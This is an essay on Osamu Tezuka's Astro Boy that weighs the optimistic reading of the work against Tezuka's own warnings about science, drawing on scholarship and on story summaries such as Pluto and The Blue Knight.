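# Osamu Tezuka on science, technology and the optimistic reading of Astro Boy

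## Astro Boy and the case for reading it as a hopeful story about technology

Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989) was a Japanese manga artist and animator who had trained as a doctor. His best-known creation is Atom, a robot boy with 100,000 horsepower and jets in his feet. Atom is the hero of the comic *Tetsuwan Atomu* ("Mighty Atom"), known in English as *Astro Boy*, and of the television series that Tezuka's studio made from it. Many readers and viewers have taken the work as a promise that scientific progress will lead to a happy future. Tezuka objected to this optimistic reading, but there were good grounds for it in the stories, the times and some of Tezuka's own actions.

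### The author, the serial and the series

Tezuka published his first work, *Diary of Ma-chan*, in a children's newspaper in 1946. He received his doctorate in medicine in 1961, according to Tezuka Productions' *Company Profile*, and in the same year set up the animation studio that became Mushi Production. By then he had been drawing Atom for ten years.

The robot Atom began as a side character in *Ambassador Atom*, a serial that ran for a year in the boys' magazine *Shōnen* from April 1951. The Japan scholar Wagner writes in *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, a 2011 essay on how the comic became a model for Japanese robotics, that readers found the story too complex and the magazine dropped it. Tezuka remembered the end more kindly. In an extract from his autobiography, *Boku wa Mangaka* ("I Am a Manga Artist"), on his official website, the chief editor tells him that Atom was the best-loved character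 and should have his own series. Tezuka hesitates because Atom is a robot. The editor replies that he wants a robot "in flesh and blood with human emotions", one that cries, laughs and gets angry for justice, so at least part of the hero's warmth came from an editor's request.

The main *Astro Boy* series ran in *Shōnen* from April 1952 to March 1968. Wagner, drawing on the manga scholar Susanne Phillipps, counts 70 adventures in that run. A newspaper sequel of 1967–1969 and scattered later stories bring the total to about 4,800 pages. Tezuka also redrew many of the older stories for later editions, and the origin story that opens the collected volumes dates from 1975. Any account of what *Astro Boy* is about therefore relies on a selection from this large body of work.

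The television version ran on Fuji Television from 1 January 1963 to 31 December 1966, for 193 half-hour episodes. It was the first animated television series in Japan. An American version first aired in 1963 and gave the work its English title. Colour remakes followed in 1980 and 2003.

The premise stays roughly the same. In 2003, half a century in the future for the first readers, Dr Tenma directs Japan's Ministry of Science. His son Tobio dies in a traffic accident, and Tenma uses everything the ministry knows to build a robot that looks exactly like the boy. He loves it as a son until he notices it does not grow. Then he sells it to a circus, where it gets the name Atom and has to perform. Dr Ochanomizu, Tenma's successor at the ministry, believes robots have rights, as humans do. He helps robots win those rights, becomes Atom's guardian and builds him robot parents and a sister, Uran.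 Atom goes to primary school with human children and fights whoever threatens people.

Astro Boy speaks more than 60 languages, solves mathematical problems in under a second, and can amplify his hearing a thousandfold. His eyes can become searchlights, he has two machine guns in his hips, and his heart runs on atomic power. He can also tell whether a person is good or bad. He cannot cry until Ochanomizu installs a mechanism for it.

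### A good robot in a hopeful genre

The clearest support for the optimistic reading is a pair of laws that Tezuka wrote into the stories. As Wagner gives them, the first is that robots exist to make people happy, and the second is that they may not injure or kill a human being. Wagner considers the portrayal of robots as helpers and friends basic to all the Atom stories and the source of the character's power as a symbol.

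Besides obeying, Atom judges for himself what is right and then does it. This was fairly new for a fictional robot in Japan in 1951, and the historian Kenji Ito (2010) set out to explain where it came from in *Vor Astro Boy*. He worked largely from a University of Maryland collection of comics and children's books that censors gathered during the American occupation of 1945–1952, and compared them with prewar Japanese fiction.

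The pre-war robots were mostly strong, stupid machines under somebody's control, or artificial organisms of flesh, like those in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* The most revealing example is "Mister F.", from a 1939 novel by Unno Jūza. A Russian scientist builds him to look like a Japanese boy and takes him to Japan, where he assumes the boy's identity and carries out secret operations for the enemy. Unno saw the mere existence of Mister F. as a sign that Japan had fallen behind in science.

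Ito finds a different mood after 1945. Villains still own many robots, but decent people with better science defeat these machines or capture them and turn them on their makers. More robots are friends and assistants, and more act on their own. Ito attributes this to very high expectations of science across Japanese society, which he traces, with some irony, to Japan's defeat. People believed that Japan had lost because it could not match American technology, and they saw the atomic bomb as proof. Tezuka later described the feeling in an interview that Wagner quotes: "We developed an inferiority complex about science."

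Atom had a close forerunner among these new works. Yokoi Fukujirō's *Putchaa in Wonderland* and its sequel, which appeared between 1946 and 1949, are set about a hundred years ahead in a society that runs on atomic energy. A scientist builds a robot boy called Perii for a woman who has lost her child in a train accident. By mistake, Perii is built with 100,000 horsepower. His maker has given him a sense of good values only, so he cannot do wrong. When an underground people devastates the Earth's surface, Perii and his human friend end the war by sneaking into the enemy capital and pouring out a Martian substance called "essence of love".

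The dead child, the good heart and even the horsepower figure reappear in Atom. I think this is the most useful part of Ito's study here, because it shows what a child who opened *Shōnen* in 1952 would have expected of a robot boy. Ito also argues that no other manga combined optimism about technology with the concerns of its day as strongly as *Astro Boy*, above all in its first story.

That first story, however, is odd evidence for the hopeful reading. In *Ambassador Atom*, human-like aliens whose planet has been destroyed take refuge on Earth. Tenma fears that food will run short and founds a secret organisation to murder them. The survivors withdraw to Antarctica and bomb the Earth's cities in revenge. When a human friend asks Atom whether he will attack those responsible for the destruction, he wrecks the Ministry of Science and then negotiates a truce. The best character in the story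 is a machine who brings peace, which supports an optimistic reading, but the worst is Tenma, the minister for science. Ito himself writes that Tezuka was probably not completely optimistic about the new prospects, and he singles out Tezuka's *Metropolis* (1949), in which an artificial being leads a robot revolt, as gloomier about technology than other manga of those years. Ito gives strong evidence of the public mood but less evidence of what Tezuka himself thought.

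### What television added

Astro Boy ran in a boys' magazine, but television introduced Atom to whole families, including many people who had presumably never read the comic. The first episode drew 27.4 per cent of the audience, and the 84th, on 29 August 1964, reached a series record of 40.7 per cent, according to the online museum Google Arts & Culture.

The television series was simpler than the comic. Tezuka's studio trimmed the stories for a broader audience, and he had to invent new ones because the weekly programme used up plots faster than he could draw them. Merchandise accompanied it, first stickers and later tin robots and plastic kits. Wagner counts both the merchandise and the broadcasts among the main reasons for Atom's fame from the 1960s on. A sticker showed a cheerful boy with his fist in the air but told no story, so a child who owned one could know Atom well without knowing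 about the circus or Dr Tenma's grief.

Television made the bright side of Atom far more visible, but the series was not all cheerful. It opens with the death of a child, and in the last episode Atom gives up his life to save the Earth from the sun. American viewers got only 104 of the 193 episodes, partly because black and white had gone out of fashion and partly because many of the plots seemed too violent and depressing for them.

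Industry and schools quickly adopted the hopeful image of Atom. By the middle of the 1960s, publishers were using him to illustrate textbooks on computers and factory automation, and Wagner describes him as a mascot for the new "Made in Japan" products. Children judged him as a piece of engineering. In an essay from those years, reprinted by Tezuka Productions, Tezuka recalls young readers telling him that a vacuum tube in Atom's brain was out of date when even a calculator used transistors. Tezuka updated his cutaway drawings of Atom's insides over time, from a few parts at the start to a tangle of wires and circuits, and by the 1980s to sensors and semiconductors.

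Tezuka also designed a robot pavilion for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, whose motto was harmony and the progress of mankind. This work fits the optimistic reading very well. Visitors met one jolly machine that took photographs, another that played games and a third that was a loudspeaker. Wagner interprets them as a demonstration that people and robots could live together without trouble. Tezuka was therefore partly responsible if the public misunderstood his views on robots.

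### The engineers who wanted to build him

The most striking supporters of the optimistic reading are people who went on to build robots. Umetani Yōji, an emeritus professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, wrote in 2005 that Japan's leading robot researchers had dreamed of Atom since middle school and studied robotics for that reason. Hirose Masato, chief developer of Honda's walking robot ASIMO, said that the company's president gave the engineers a one-sentence order in 1986: "Build an Astro Boy!" The laboratory kept the complete manga on a shelf, though Hirose said the engineers used it for inspiration, not as a blueprint. Some researchers speak of an "Astro Boy effect", and the science journalist Tajika Nobukazu saw the unusually large share of Japanese scientists who work on robots as a sign of it.

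These accounts are limited evidence that Astro Boy explains Japanese robotics. They are grown men's memories of why they chose a career, and nobody interviews the readers who loved Atom and chose other careers. The number of roboticists could as easily reflect what Japanese industry was willing to pay for. The profession also stood to gain from a popular mascot. In a 2007 lecture that Wagner summarises, Ito pointed out that the stories mention Atom's birthday, 7 April 2003, only once and briefly, and that by then children preferred newer characters. Licensing companies, newspapers and roboticists together revived it. Wagner's search of the *Asahi Shimbun* and its weekly magazine *AERA* found more than 300 articles on Astro Boy for that year. Umetani was complaining that too many of his colleagues were chasing dreams and putting on shows, and he saw ASIMO as a prime example. Honda has since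 retired ASIMO and, as Japan Today's *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO* (2026) reports, now works on a robotic hand for factories.

The testimony is more useful as evidence about *Astro Boy*. Engineers who kept the complete manga in the laboratory knew Atom from more than the sticker, and they still wanted to build him.

A remark credited to Tezuka himself seems to support the hopeful reading. *Tezuka Osamu the Dawn of TV animation*, an online exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, describes real robots that walk on two legs, carry things and serve as friends of humans, and adds that all this may be said to have originated with *Astro Boy*. The passage is credited "by Tezuka Osamu", with no date or source. Google opened the collection on 7 April 2014 (Loo, 2014, *Google Cultural Institute Unveils Osamu Tezuka Collection Online*), 25 years after Tezuka's death. "Tezuka Osamu" is also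 the name of the partner collection that supplied the material, so the credit may mean the institution. Some passages with the same credit, such as an account of meeting Walt Disney, are clearly Tezuka's own memories, but others sound as if a curator wrote them.

Tezuka could have written the remark, since walking robots existed in Japan from the 1970s. But it is hard to reconcile with what he said in a discussion with six researchers, printed in the journal of the Robotics Society of Japan in March 1986. The researchers kept telling him how much Atom had influenced their work. According to Wagner, Tezuka would not accept this and said that they were really driven by the human wish to create a likeness of oneself. It is safer to treat the line in the exhibit as an example of how others present Tezuka than as his own opinion.

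### Atom at work in 2025 and 2026

Tezuka Productions notes on its website that people use Atom as "a symbol of science technology", and mentions robot engineers who hope to make robots like him. The company has helped keep that use going. On 19 March 2025, it and Pasona Group, a large Japanese staffing firm, announced a new character, "NEO Astro Boy", for Pasona's pavilion at that year's World Expo, again in Osaka. The character guided visitors round the pavilion and starred in a short film. Pineda describes the plot in *World Expo to Show 3D Anime Short With Astro Boy, Black Jack*. Atom gives his life to keep a crowded space colony from colliding with the sun, much as he did to save the Earth at the end of 1966, but this time Black Jack, the surgeon from another Tezuka manga, brings him back.

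The Young Reporter (2025), a student publication in Hong Kong, treated Pasona's choice of Atom as its pavilion guide as an example of companies using cute characters to explain complex ideas. Pasona Group's own page about the pavilion made a larger claim, that Atom had been "a symbol of technological optimism and human-robot harmony" ever since his debut. This is advertising copy, and it overstates how early he became such a symbol, since he demolished the Ministry of Science in his debut.

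Not every current use relies on Atom as a symbol. *'Astro Boy Reboot' Brings Secret Identity Twist To Anime Icon* (Motamayor, June 2026) describes a French animated reboot that splits Atom's time between everyday life and superheroics and borrows from the sitcom. At a Tokyo trade fair in May, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro argued, without mentioning Atom, that Japan is the ideal place to bring robots into society because its culture is receptive to robotics (ABC News, *Humanoids dance and thread needles*, 2026).

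## What Tezuka said against that reading, and what he warned of

Pasona described Atom as a symbol of technological optimism 36 years after Tezuka's death, but Tezuka had heard much the same description while he was alive, and it annoyed him. His objections, as far as anyone can date them, came after the serial ended in 1968. His warnings about science are older, and the first probably appeared in print before he had drawn Atom. The dates matter because an author looking back on an old success may describe it as he now wishes he had written it.

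### Warnings from before Atom

In September 1944 Tezuka's school cancelled its classes and the authorities sent him, at 15, to work in an army arsenal in Osaka. When his superiors caught him drawing comics, they punished him by sending him up the factory watchtower to look out for American bombers. During one raid, a bomb hit the roof two metres below him. He later heard that it had killed everyone in the shelter underneath. Yuki Tanaka's *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010) quotes his account of walking to the river afterwards, past craters full of bodies that no longer looked human. Tanaka, a research professor at the Hiroshima Peace Institute, traces Tezuka's mistrust of military leaders and his fear of what people would do with scientific knowledge to that day.

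Tezuka also drew a different lesson from the war, that Japan had been too weak in science. In the interview about the "inferiority complex", which Wagner quotes, he contrasted the American atomic bombs with the bamboo and paper balloons that the Japanese military was using to try to start forest fires in America. Wagner suggests that he meant Atom partly as proof of what Japanese high technology could do. This is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that he did not create the message of technological optimism, though both may be true, since he was 22 and working to a monthly deadline.

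The fear soon appeared in his comics. Tanaka quotes a warning that human beings "may destroy themselves because of the science that they over-develop" as an example of how Tezuka ended *Metropolis* and another science-fiction manga, *Zero-Man*, but doesn't say which of the two it comes from. *Metropolis* dates from 1949, two years before Atom's first appearance. *Zero-Man* came out about ten years after *Metropolis*, in the middle of the Atom serial.

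*The Future World* appeared in 1951, the year *Ambassador Atom* began. In the story, two great powers fight until they have almost wiped each other out, and poisonous gas closes in on the Earth. Their leaders embrace and cheer for peace and world culture as the gas comes down on them. Then a chemical reaction turns the gas into oxygen, and humanity survives. The story ends with a biologist saying that some superior creature may one day conquer humans as humans once conquered the apes, and that people who want to survive must stop fighting each other.

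Tezuka presumably wanted children to remember these lines, because he put them at the very end of the stories, where a children's comic of that time would put its moral. Science fiction needs a threat, but he was worried about science well before Astro Boy became famous.

### What he said while the serial was running

Tezuka's essay "I and Astro Boy" appeared in a book on the science of robots from Kobunsha, the publisher of *Shōnen*. He writes that he began *Astro Boy* almost fifteen years earlier, which dates the essay to about 1966, near the end of the run. When he started, he recalls, there were no artificial satellites, nobody had heard of Yuri Gagarin, and television was only a dream. Adults thought that comics filled children's heads with harmful fantasies. Since then the fantasies had come true, so he had to redraw some of his old pages.

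The same children who complained about the vacuum tube in Atom's brain were already imagining robots with computer brains and atomic engines that would fly about and help people in daily life. This is very close to the optimistic reading, and Tezuka describes it without objecting, at a time when he could have corrected it in the next month's instalment. He sounds amused by these readers and perhaps a little proud of them.

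He was less happy with the television series, mainly because of the quality of its animation. In reminiscences that Google Arts & Culture credits to him, and that read like his own, he explains that his new studio needed a regular project to support its staff, so he proposed a weekly half-hour programme. When the staff told him this was impossible, he suggested using fewer pictures and covering up the lack of movement with lines. Yet he also held that animation means the movement of living things, and that "motionless animation does not make sense". After Walt Disney's death in December 1966, he described his own television work as limited motion under the motto "cheap and fast". He said he really wanted the excitement that only well-animated pictures can create.

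His quarrel with American television was more about the content of the stories. Frederik Schodt, his English translator, interpreter and friend, described it to Ervin-Gore in a 2002 interview for the American publisher Dark Horse. Some American producers thought Atom looked too human, and they disliked seeing him smash other robots or get smashed himself. These limits frustrated Tezuka, as did parents' groups in Japan that objected to violence in comics. He does not seem to have complained that the producers were making technology look too rosy. Still, a series that is not allowed to show a human-looking robot being harmed will have trouble showing how badly robots can be treated.

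Tezuka voiced one doubt about progress when recalling his television work of 1965 and 1966. He said that everyday life had seemed to be approaching the future he had drawn in *Astro Boy*, so for another series he chose *Jungle Emperor*, a story about wild animals with the lion Leo as its hero. Even there he had to change the setting of his original comic, because bulldozers were now at work in the real jungle. He wished that Leo's home could stay hidden deep in the forest, where humans would not disturb the animals, and said he would not give up this wish however far science advanced. He does not welcome the arrival of Astro Boy's world in this remark, which is undated and may have been made long after the series.

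### The objection to the optimistic reading

In *Boku wa Mangaka*, published the year after the serial ended, Tezuka recalls that his editor asked for a robot with human feelings. He also recalls that the magazine first announced the series as *Tetsujin Atomu*, "Iron Man Atom", then changed the title because "iron man" gave a heavy impression. The editor wanted children to feel close to the hero. In Tezuka's account, the editor did not ask for a favourable picture of science.

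A stronger version of this account appears in Tezuka's later interviews, which Wagner summarises from Schodt's book *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007). Tezuka said several times that he had been much more pessimistic about technology than people assumed. He had wanted to write about discrimination against people who look or think differently, and had used robots and humans as a parable for it. But his publishers, along with many letter writers and interviewers, had asked him to put a positive view of technology into the story.

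The parable about injustice in Astro Boy gives little support to a pessimistic view of technology. A story about the unjust treatment of robots needs robots that deserve better, and such robots make robotics appealing. A child could understand that the humans were wrong to despise Atom and still want to build him.

The pressure from publishers helps Tezuka's case by explaining how a pessimist came to write something that so many people found cheerful. But it hurts his case if he gave the publishers even part of what they asked for, because then he had put some of the hopeful message that readers found in *Astro Boy* there himself. Wagner concludes that readers and publishers did to some extent steer his picture of robots in the direction they wanted.

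By the time of these interviews, Tezuka also had a reason to stress the darker side of the work. Schodt first met him in 1976 or 1977, when Schodt and a friend asked his company for permission to translate *Phoenix*, his long cycle of stories about the desire for eternal life. In a review of Schodt's book, Greenberg writes that Atom's success had become something of a burden to Tezuka in his later years, when he was trying to take his work in a more serious direction. The 1980 colour remake was an attempt to balance his old and new sensibilities that, in Greenberg's view, failed. An artist in that position will naturally want people to know that his most famous children's character had a serious purpose, though he may also be right that it did.

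Tezuka also tended to turn down compliments. In *Mushirareppanashi*, a 1981 book of his conversations, he talks with Tagawa Suihō, an older cartoonist known for the comic *Norakuro*, and calls *Astro Boy* "faddish material" by comparison. He was being polite to his elder, so the remark is weak evidence of his considered opinion of the work. In another of the conversations, the singer Judy Ongg praises the humanism of his comics, and he replies that they "do not depict anything humanistic at all" and that all manga are against the establishment. He was just as reluctant to accept the roboticists' tributes in 1986.

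Tezuka's bluntest rejection of the optimistic reading is a passage that Wagner paraphrases from a book published in 1997, eight years after Tezuka's death. The passage mentions *Black Jack*, which began in November 1973, so it dates from at least five years after the serial ended. Tezuka says people endlessly interpret *Astro Boy* as showing a rosy future full of technology, which he calls wrong and *meiwaku*, a word for something that causes other people trouble. He argues that anyone who reads his works ought to see that they show science and technology, including robots, damaging humaneness. (Wagner's German word, *Menschlichkeit*, refers to humane feeling more than to the human species.) He says most readers see only the surface of *Astro Boy*, a champion of justice with 100,000 horsepower and an atomic engine, and do not understand his message at all.

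Tezuka makes a definite claim about his own intentions, which nobody was better placed to know, but the evidence he offers is weaker. Besides *Astro Boy*, Wagner's paraphrase mentions *Zero-Man*, *Black Jack* and *Phoenix*, and a boy who read *Shōnen* in 1955 could not have read *Zero-Man* or *Black Jack* because neither existed yet. These titles are good evidence that Tezuka had dark thoughts about science, but only the *Astro Boy* stories can show whether their readers should have noticed those thoughts.

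### The "last chance" in Save Our Mother Earth

Kobunsha published *Save Our Mother Earth* in 1989, after Tezuka died that February. *共同参画社会の先駆者* (Tanioka, 2023), an essay on Tezuka's philosophy by the president of Osaka University of Commerce, describes the book as a collection of lectures, remarks and articles. The pieces may therefore date from different times.

Tanioka quotes a passage that sets out the main argument. Tezuka writes that films, novels and comics have often told of humanity dying out through nuclear war or air pollution, but that this is ceasing to be fiction, and he feels he must speak while there is still time. He says that pollution has reached the summits of the Himalayas, Antarctica and all the seas, that forests in Africa, Thailand and the Philippines have disappeared beyond recovery, and that chlorofluorocarbons are destroying the ozone layer. In his view, the progress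 of science was supposed to bring humanity happiness, but it has become a villain that torments the Earth. He writes that the crisis goes well beyond anything in his own comics, which people once laughed at as absurd.

He was referring to the stories in which everybody dies. He had made almost the same observation, that reality had caught up with his fantasies, in "I and Astro Boy" some twenty years earlier. That time he was talking about satellites and television, and the worst consequence was that he had to redraw some pages.

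Two shorter extracts from the book appear in *Message for Earth*, a collection of quotations on Tezuka's official website. In one he writes that humans have "relentlessly pursued material happiness" without hesitation, and that now may be "our last chance to stop, take a look around, and think". In the other he warns that people will certainly suffer for their carelessness and lack of respect for nature.

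In these extracts, Tezuka blames desire more than machines. In his account, people pursue what they want without pausing, and science lets them do so ever faster. Giving up science would therefore not be enough, since the desire would remain. He asks people to pause and consider what they are doing. His examples in the longer passage are quite ordinary for the late 1980s, when many writers worried about forests and the ozone layer, and he does not mention robots there.

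Some of the sharper lines in *Message for Earth* are probably not Tezuka's. They are in the longer paragraphs below the quotations, and these paragraphs appear to be the website's own commentary. Among other things, they condemn the arrogance of people with powerful technology and the idea of leaving children to robot carers. One mentions that pet robots are already on the market, but the first well-known one, Sony's Aibo, went on sale ten years after Tezuka died.

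### Computers and the "people" of the future

Tezuka wrote about thinking machines in "The Android: Astro Boy's Futurism", an essay for the magazine *Weekly Yomiuri*. *Message for Earth* gives an extract without a date, so it is unclear whether he wrote it during the serial or afterwards.

Tezuka argues that as people use computers more and more, they become free from the tasks of production and from intellectual work. Or perhaps, he says, computers have really banished people from this work, and people are becoming "mere slaves of computers". In that case, the robots may turn into the humans and become the "people", he tells the reader, "including you, of the future".

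Machines taking over people's work could be described here as either freeing people or banishing them. The machines do the same jobs in both cases, and a person who no longer has to work looks much like one who is no longer allowed to. Tezuka does not explain how anyone could tell which had happened. He seems to assume that making things and thinking are a large part of what makes someone a person, because otherwise it is hard to see why robots should be called people once they take over the work. Someone who thinks that people are most themselves in their free time could accept all his facts and reject his conclusion.

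At least in English, the last phrase could mean either that robots will take the reader's place or that the reader will become something like a robot. Neither reading involves a revolt like the one in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, where the robots wipe out humankind. The people in Tezuka's essay lose their position because they find computers useful. This is the closest he comes in these essays to a warning about the world of *Astro Boy*, where robots do much of society's work.

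### What he still hoped of science

Tezuka never wrote as if science had been a mistake from the start. Even the bitter passage in *Save Our Mother Earth* depends on the idea that progress was meant to make people happy, and it still offers a last chance. Looking back on how he had thought of Atom, he remembered wishing that people could use nuclear science for peaceful purposes. But Yamamoto (2024), in *Representations of Nuclear Energy*, shows that the bomb test Tezuka connected with this wish took place after *Ambassador Atom* had ended. His memory was evidently imperfect, which is a reason to treat his later accounts of his intentions with some care.

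Tanaka compares Tezuka with Čapek, whom Tezuka had read closely. Both asked whether science would make people happy or destroy them. Čapek's *War with the Newts*, a novel about intelligent salamanders, ends with a prediction of disaster for humankind, while Tezuka's *The Future World* ends with breathable air. Tanaka concludes that Tezuka, unlike Čapek, never gave up hope that people are basically wise enough to use their knowledge for their own happiness.

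Kamijo's *【本と名言365】手塚治虫*, a magazine column on famous sayings, discusses an undated remark in which Tezuka says that however all-powerful science becomes, people are badly wrong if they think they can be like gods. He says they remain foolish creatures, one kind of living thing among others. Someone who believes this can still want better medicine or a robot that helps in the house, but will not expect better machines to produce better people. Tanaka's "basically wise enough" may therefore be a little too kind, though Tezuka probably wouldn't have asked people to stop and think if he had thought them hopelessly foolish.

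Tanioka makes a similar guess, and he calls it a guess because he never asked Tezuka. He believes Tezuka thought science had to develop in a way that makes humanity happy. He also believes the Japanese have fewer negative feelings about the word "robot" than people in any other country, and he gives Tezuka part of the credit for teaching them that robots are friends.

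## Conflict between humans and robots in the stories

Tezuka complained that most readers of *Astro Boy* missed his message. Conflict between humans and robots is easy to find in the stories, and in one of them it becomes a war. But people mistreat robots at least as often as robots harm people, and when a robot does harm, a human is usually responsible.

### From two peoples to humans and robots

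In *Ambassador Atom*, the robot Atom mediates a quarrel over food between humans and refugees from space. The refugees are doubles of the people on Earth, except for their bigger ears, and people welcome them at first. As Tanaka points out in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, Atom can mediate because he is artificial. He has no double among the newcomers, so he belongs to neither side. Under the peace he arranges, half of the humans and half of the newcomers leave together to look for another planet, so there are fewer people to feed on Earth and the two groups share it.

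Tanaka connects the story with the fire-bombing of Osaka and with an incident during the American occupation. A soldier beat Tezuka for trying to stop him from tearing up a picture Tezuka had drawn to sell to the troops. Tanaka believes Tezuka learned from these experiences how absurd it is for races to fight. Tanaka also sees the abandoned Atom as a counterpart of Japan's many war orphans, who had to earn a place in society by being useful.

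Tanaka argues that reconciliation remained the aim of the whole series after the first story, which was about confrontation and reconciliation between two races. The opponents later became humans and robots. When robots rebel, Atom often cannot decide whose side to take. He secures people's happiness in the end, often by sacrificing his own body, and then somebody rebuilds him.

This strongly supports Tezuka's account of his own work, but it rests on few examples. Besides *Ambassador Atom*, Tanaka retells only *The Blue Knight*, out of roughly 70 adventures in *Shōnen*. He also writes in the same essay that the conflicts in *Astro Boy* are usually between immoral adults and innocent children. Each description fits some of the stories, but neither fits *Frankenstein* very well.

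### A broken robot in criminal hands

*Frankenstein* ran from November 1952 to April 1953, in the first year of the main series. A robot named Frankenstein malfunctions in the factory where he works, destroys the other robots there and disappears. He is a giant in black with a square head, like the monster in James Whale's 1931 film. A villain gets control of him and uses him to commit crimes. Atom, who is the size of a child, stops him, punishes him and turns him into a good robot.

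This story has little friction in Tezuka's sense. The robot has no grievance against people, and the trouble comes from a mechanical fault and a criminal. Yamamoto reads the story as taking a modern but naive view, in which science and technology are good or evil depending on how people use them. An optimist can easily accept this view, because it implies that people can fix bad technology by catching the criminal and repairing the machine.

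Yamamoto sees a darker parallel in the title. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist who makes a living creature and then flees from it in disgust. The creature, alone and persecuted for its ugliness, kills members of Frankenstein's family. Dr Tenma also made a living being and rejected him, and Yamamoto calls Atom a "cursed child" for that reason. A boy who knew the monster only from the film would probably have missed the connection. Atom never takes revenge, though he has much the same cause for it as Shelley's creature.

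### The Greatest Robot on Earth

The Pluto story ran from June 1964 to January 1965, when the television series was most popular. A deposed sultan hires a scientist to build Pluto, a giant horned robot. Pluto must destroy the seven strongest robots in the world, including Atom, and become king of the robots so that his master can enjoy that power through him. Eisenbeis (2023), in *From Astro Boy to Pluto*, blames the man who gives the orders and considers Pluto largely innocent.

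So far this is *Frankenstein* again on a larger scale, but Pluto is in perfect working order and has a mind of his own. "I have no hatred of you," he tells his second opponent, in a line quoted by Smith (2009) in *Astro Boy 3 by Osamu Tezuka*, and then explains that he must obey his master's order. He makes friends with Atom's sister, Uran, and lets her put stickers on his chest. The reviewer Woodrow Phoenix notes that Pluto does decent things to make up for the killing, but his programming prevents him from stopping. Pluto is dangerous because he obeys, whereas the optimistic reading treats a robot's obedience as a large part of what makes him safe.

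Pluto's victims are sympathetic too. Epsilon, an Australian robot, works with children who love him. After his defeat, his hands are still clutching a child who had wandered too near the fight.

Atom does not behave perfectly either. He becomes convinced that he needs a million horsepower to beat Pluto, ten times what he has. Ochanomizu refuses to give it to him and keeps telling him that the greatest robot is the one who helps people, but Atom gets the upgrade from Dr Tenma anyway. He eventually persuades Pluto to help him prevent a volcanic eruption, and the two end up on the same side against another robot, Bora. Tezuka increased the power that readers knew Atom for, then showed that it was not what mattered. ComicsAlliance's *Splitting The Atom* describes the ending as sombre but hopeful.

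### Did the adaptations hide the darkness?

The manga artist Naoki Urasawa read *The Greatest Robot on Earth* when he was four. Nearly 40 years later he began to retell it as *Pluto*, an eight-volume murder mystery with a robot detective as its main character. Robots have rights in its world, but prejudice against them remains strong. Urasawa disagrees with the many readers who describe *Pluto* as a dark version of a children's classic. In an interview quoted in Popverse's *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker*, he calls the light-hearted Tezuka "a common misconception" and says that Tezuka's stories were always very dark. In his view, animation and other adaptations, some shown in prime time, made them look wholesome.

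The first television series partly supports him. According to Eisenbeis, the series had the sultan take comic falls and Pluto save Atom's life at the end of the first of two episodes. It also dropped Atom's longing for more power and Epsilon's doubts about killing Pluto by underhand means. But Pluto still dies, because he cannot escape his programming. The 1980 remake restored much of Atom's inner conflict. At its end, Ochanomizu explains that people with power always want to show it off and will eventually destroy themselves with it, though he believes humans and robots can overcome this and live in peace.

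Yamamoto also traces Atom's light-hearted image to television and finds plenty of dark and tragic stories in the comic of the 1950s. Urasawa has a stake in this view, since a darker original makes *Pluto* more faithful. Speaking to Osmond (2019), in *Naoki Urasawa*, he cited Atom's flight into the sun with a bomb strapped to him as proof that Tezuka was not a mainstream commercial artist. That appears to be the ending of the first television series. If so, the example counts against him, because the darkness came from an adaptation rather than the comic.

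Natsume (2022), a critic who grew up with the comic, gives more direct evidence of what a child could notice. In *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy*, he remembers a scene from the 1958 story *Crucifix Island* in which a villain's gun blows open the hatch in Atom's chest, Atom freezes like a wooden doll, and somebody kicks him. As a boy, Natsume was hurt that Atom could change in an instant from a living being into a mere automaton. He found nothing like it in *Gigantor*, a rival comic about a giant robot, which he says was more popular. Natsume went on to write books about Tezuka, so he was hardly a typical reader, but he found the scene painful without an adult telling him it was.

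### The revolt of the Blue Knight

*The Blue Knight* is the best case for Tezuka's claim. Tanaka and the fan site Astro Boy Online both say it ended in March 1966 with Atom destroyed. Tanaka describes Atom as beyond repair, and the site dates the story's start to October 1965. The series continued after it, although Tanaka calls it the last episode. The next story, in which Ochanomizu tries to repair Atom, also began in March 1966, as Astro Boy Wiki's *Astro Boy Reborn* confirms, and the serial ran until *Shōnen* folded with its March 1968 issue. The series would be a much gloomier work if it had ended with a robot revolt and the death of its hero.

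The revolt is against the robot law. Its two main rules, that robots must make people happy and never harm them, sound kind to humans but not to robots. The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19*, a review of the English edition, describes laws that protect humans but make robots slaves, with no freedom of thought or movement. At Atom's school, a human classmate called Shibugaki hits a new robot boy, Tonto, and dares him to hit back, knowing that the law forbids it. Tonto hits him. Atom rightly warns Tonto that he could have killed Shibugaki, but the law still gives robots no protection from bullies.

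The Blue Knight, an armoured robot who rides a flying mechanical horse, attacks mines where robots labour and plants that scrap old robots. He feels no remorse when people die. He wants a country where no robot has to obey humans, and he asks Atom to join him. Atom refuses because innocent people would be killed, and the two fight.

Then Count Burg, a nobleman, gets hold of the Knight's sword, which shocks some robots when they touch it but not others. Burg argues that any robot who can hold the sword must be the same kind as the Knight and therefore dangerous. The police have copies of the sword made, test every robot and drag off those who feel no shock to be scrapped. Ochanomizu objects, but the authorities overrule him. Atom, Uran and their brother Cobalt pass the test, but their parents fail. Atom takes his parents from the police by force, and the whole family joins the Knight and hundreds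 of other fugitives in the mountains. Atom still does not want to hurt people needlessly, but he now supports a robot nation.

Burg's army attacks with tanks and missiles and paralyses the robots with an electromagnetic pulse. The robots still win, after their civilians give their energy to the fighters. When the Knight decides to execute the captured soldiers, Atom turns against him. The Knight's maker, Dr Los, arrives and begins to explain the Knight's past. The Knight throws his spear at Los, but Atom steps in the way and is destroyed.

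The reader learns only now why the Knight hates humans. Burg had married the Knight's sister, Maria, even though he despised robots. When she objected to him whipping his robot servants, he beat her too, and when her little brother Tonto came to rescue her, he smashed them both to pieces. Dr Los could not bear to throw the bodies away. He secretly altered the Knight so that he could change into either of them, and the Tonto at Atom's school was in fact the Knight. The Knight came to hate Dr Los for this. After Atom's death, the Knight repents and asks the scientists to repair Atom. Burg breaks free and kills the Knight from behind with his own spear.

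Atom is therefore on both sides of this war and dies for a human. The reconciliation that Tanaka considers the aim of the series happens, but lasts only until Burg gets loose. The robot who apologised is dead, and nobody seems to have changed the law. Even when Ochanomizu rebukes the Knight by saying that some robots are ready to die for humans, he is praising robots for the devotion that the law demands of them.

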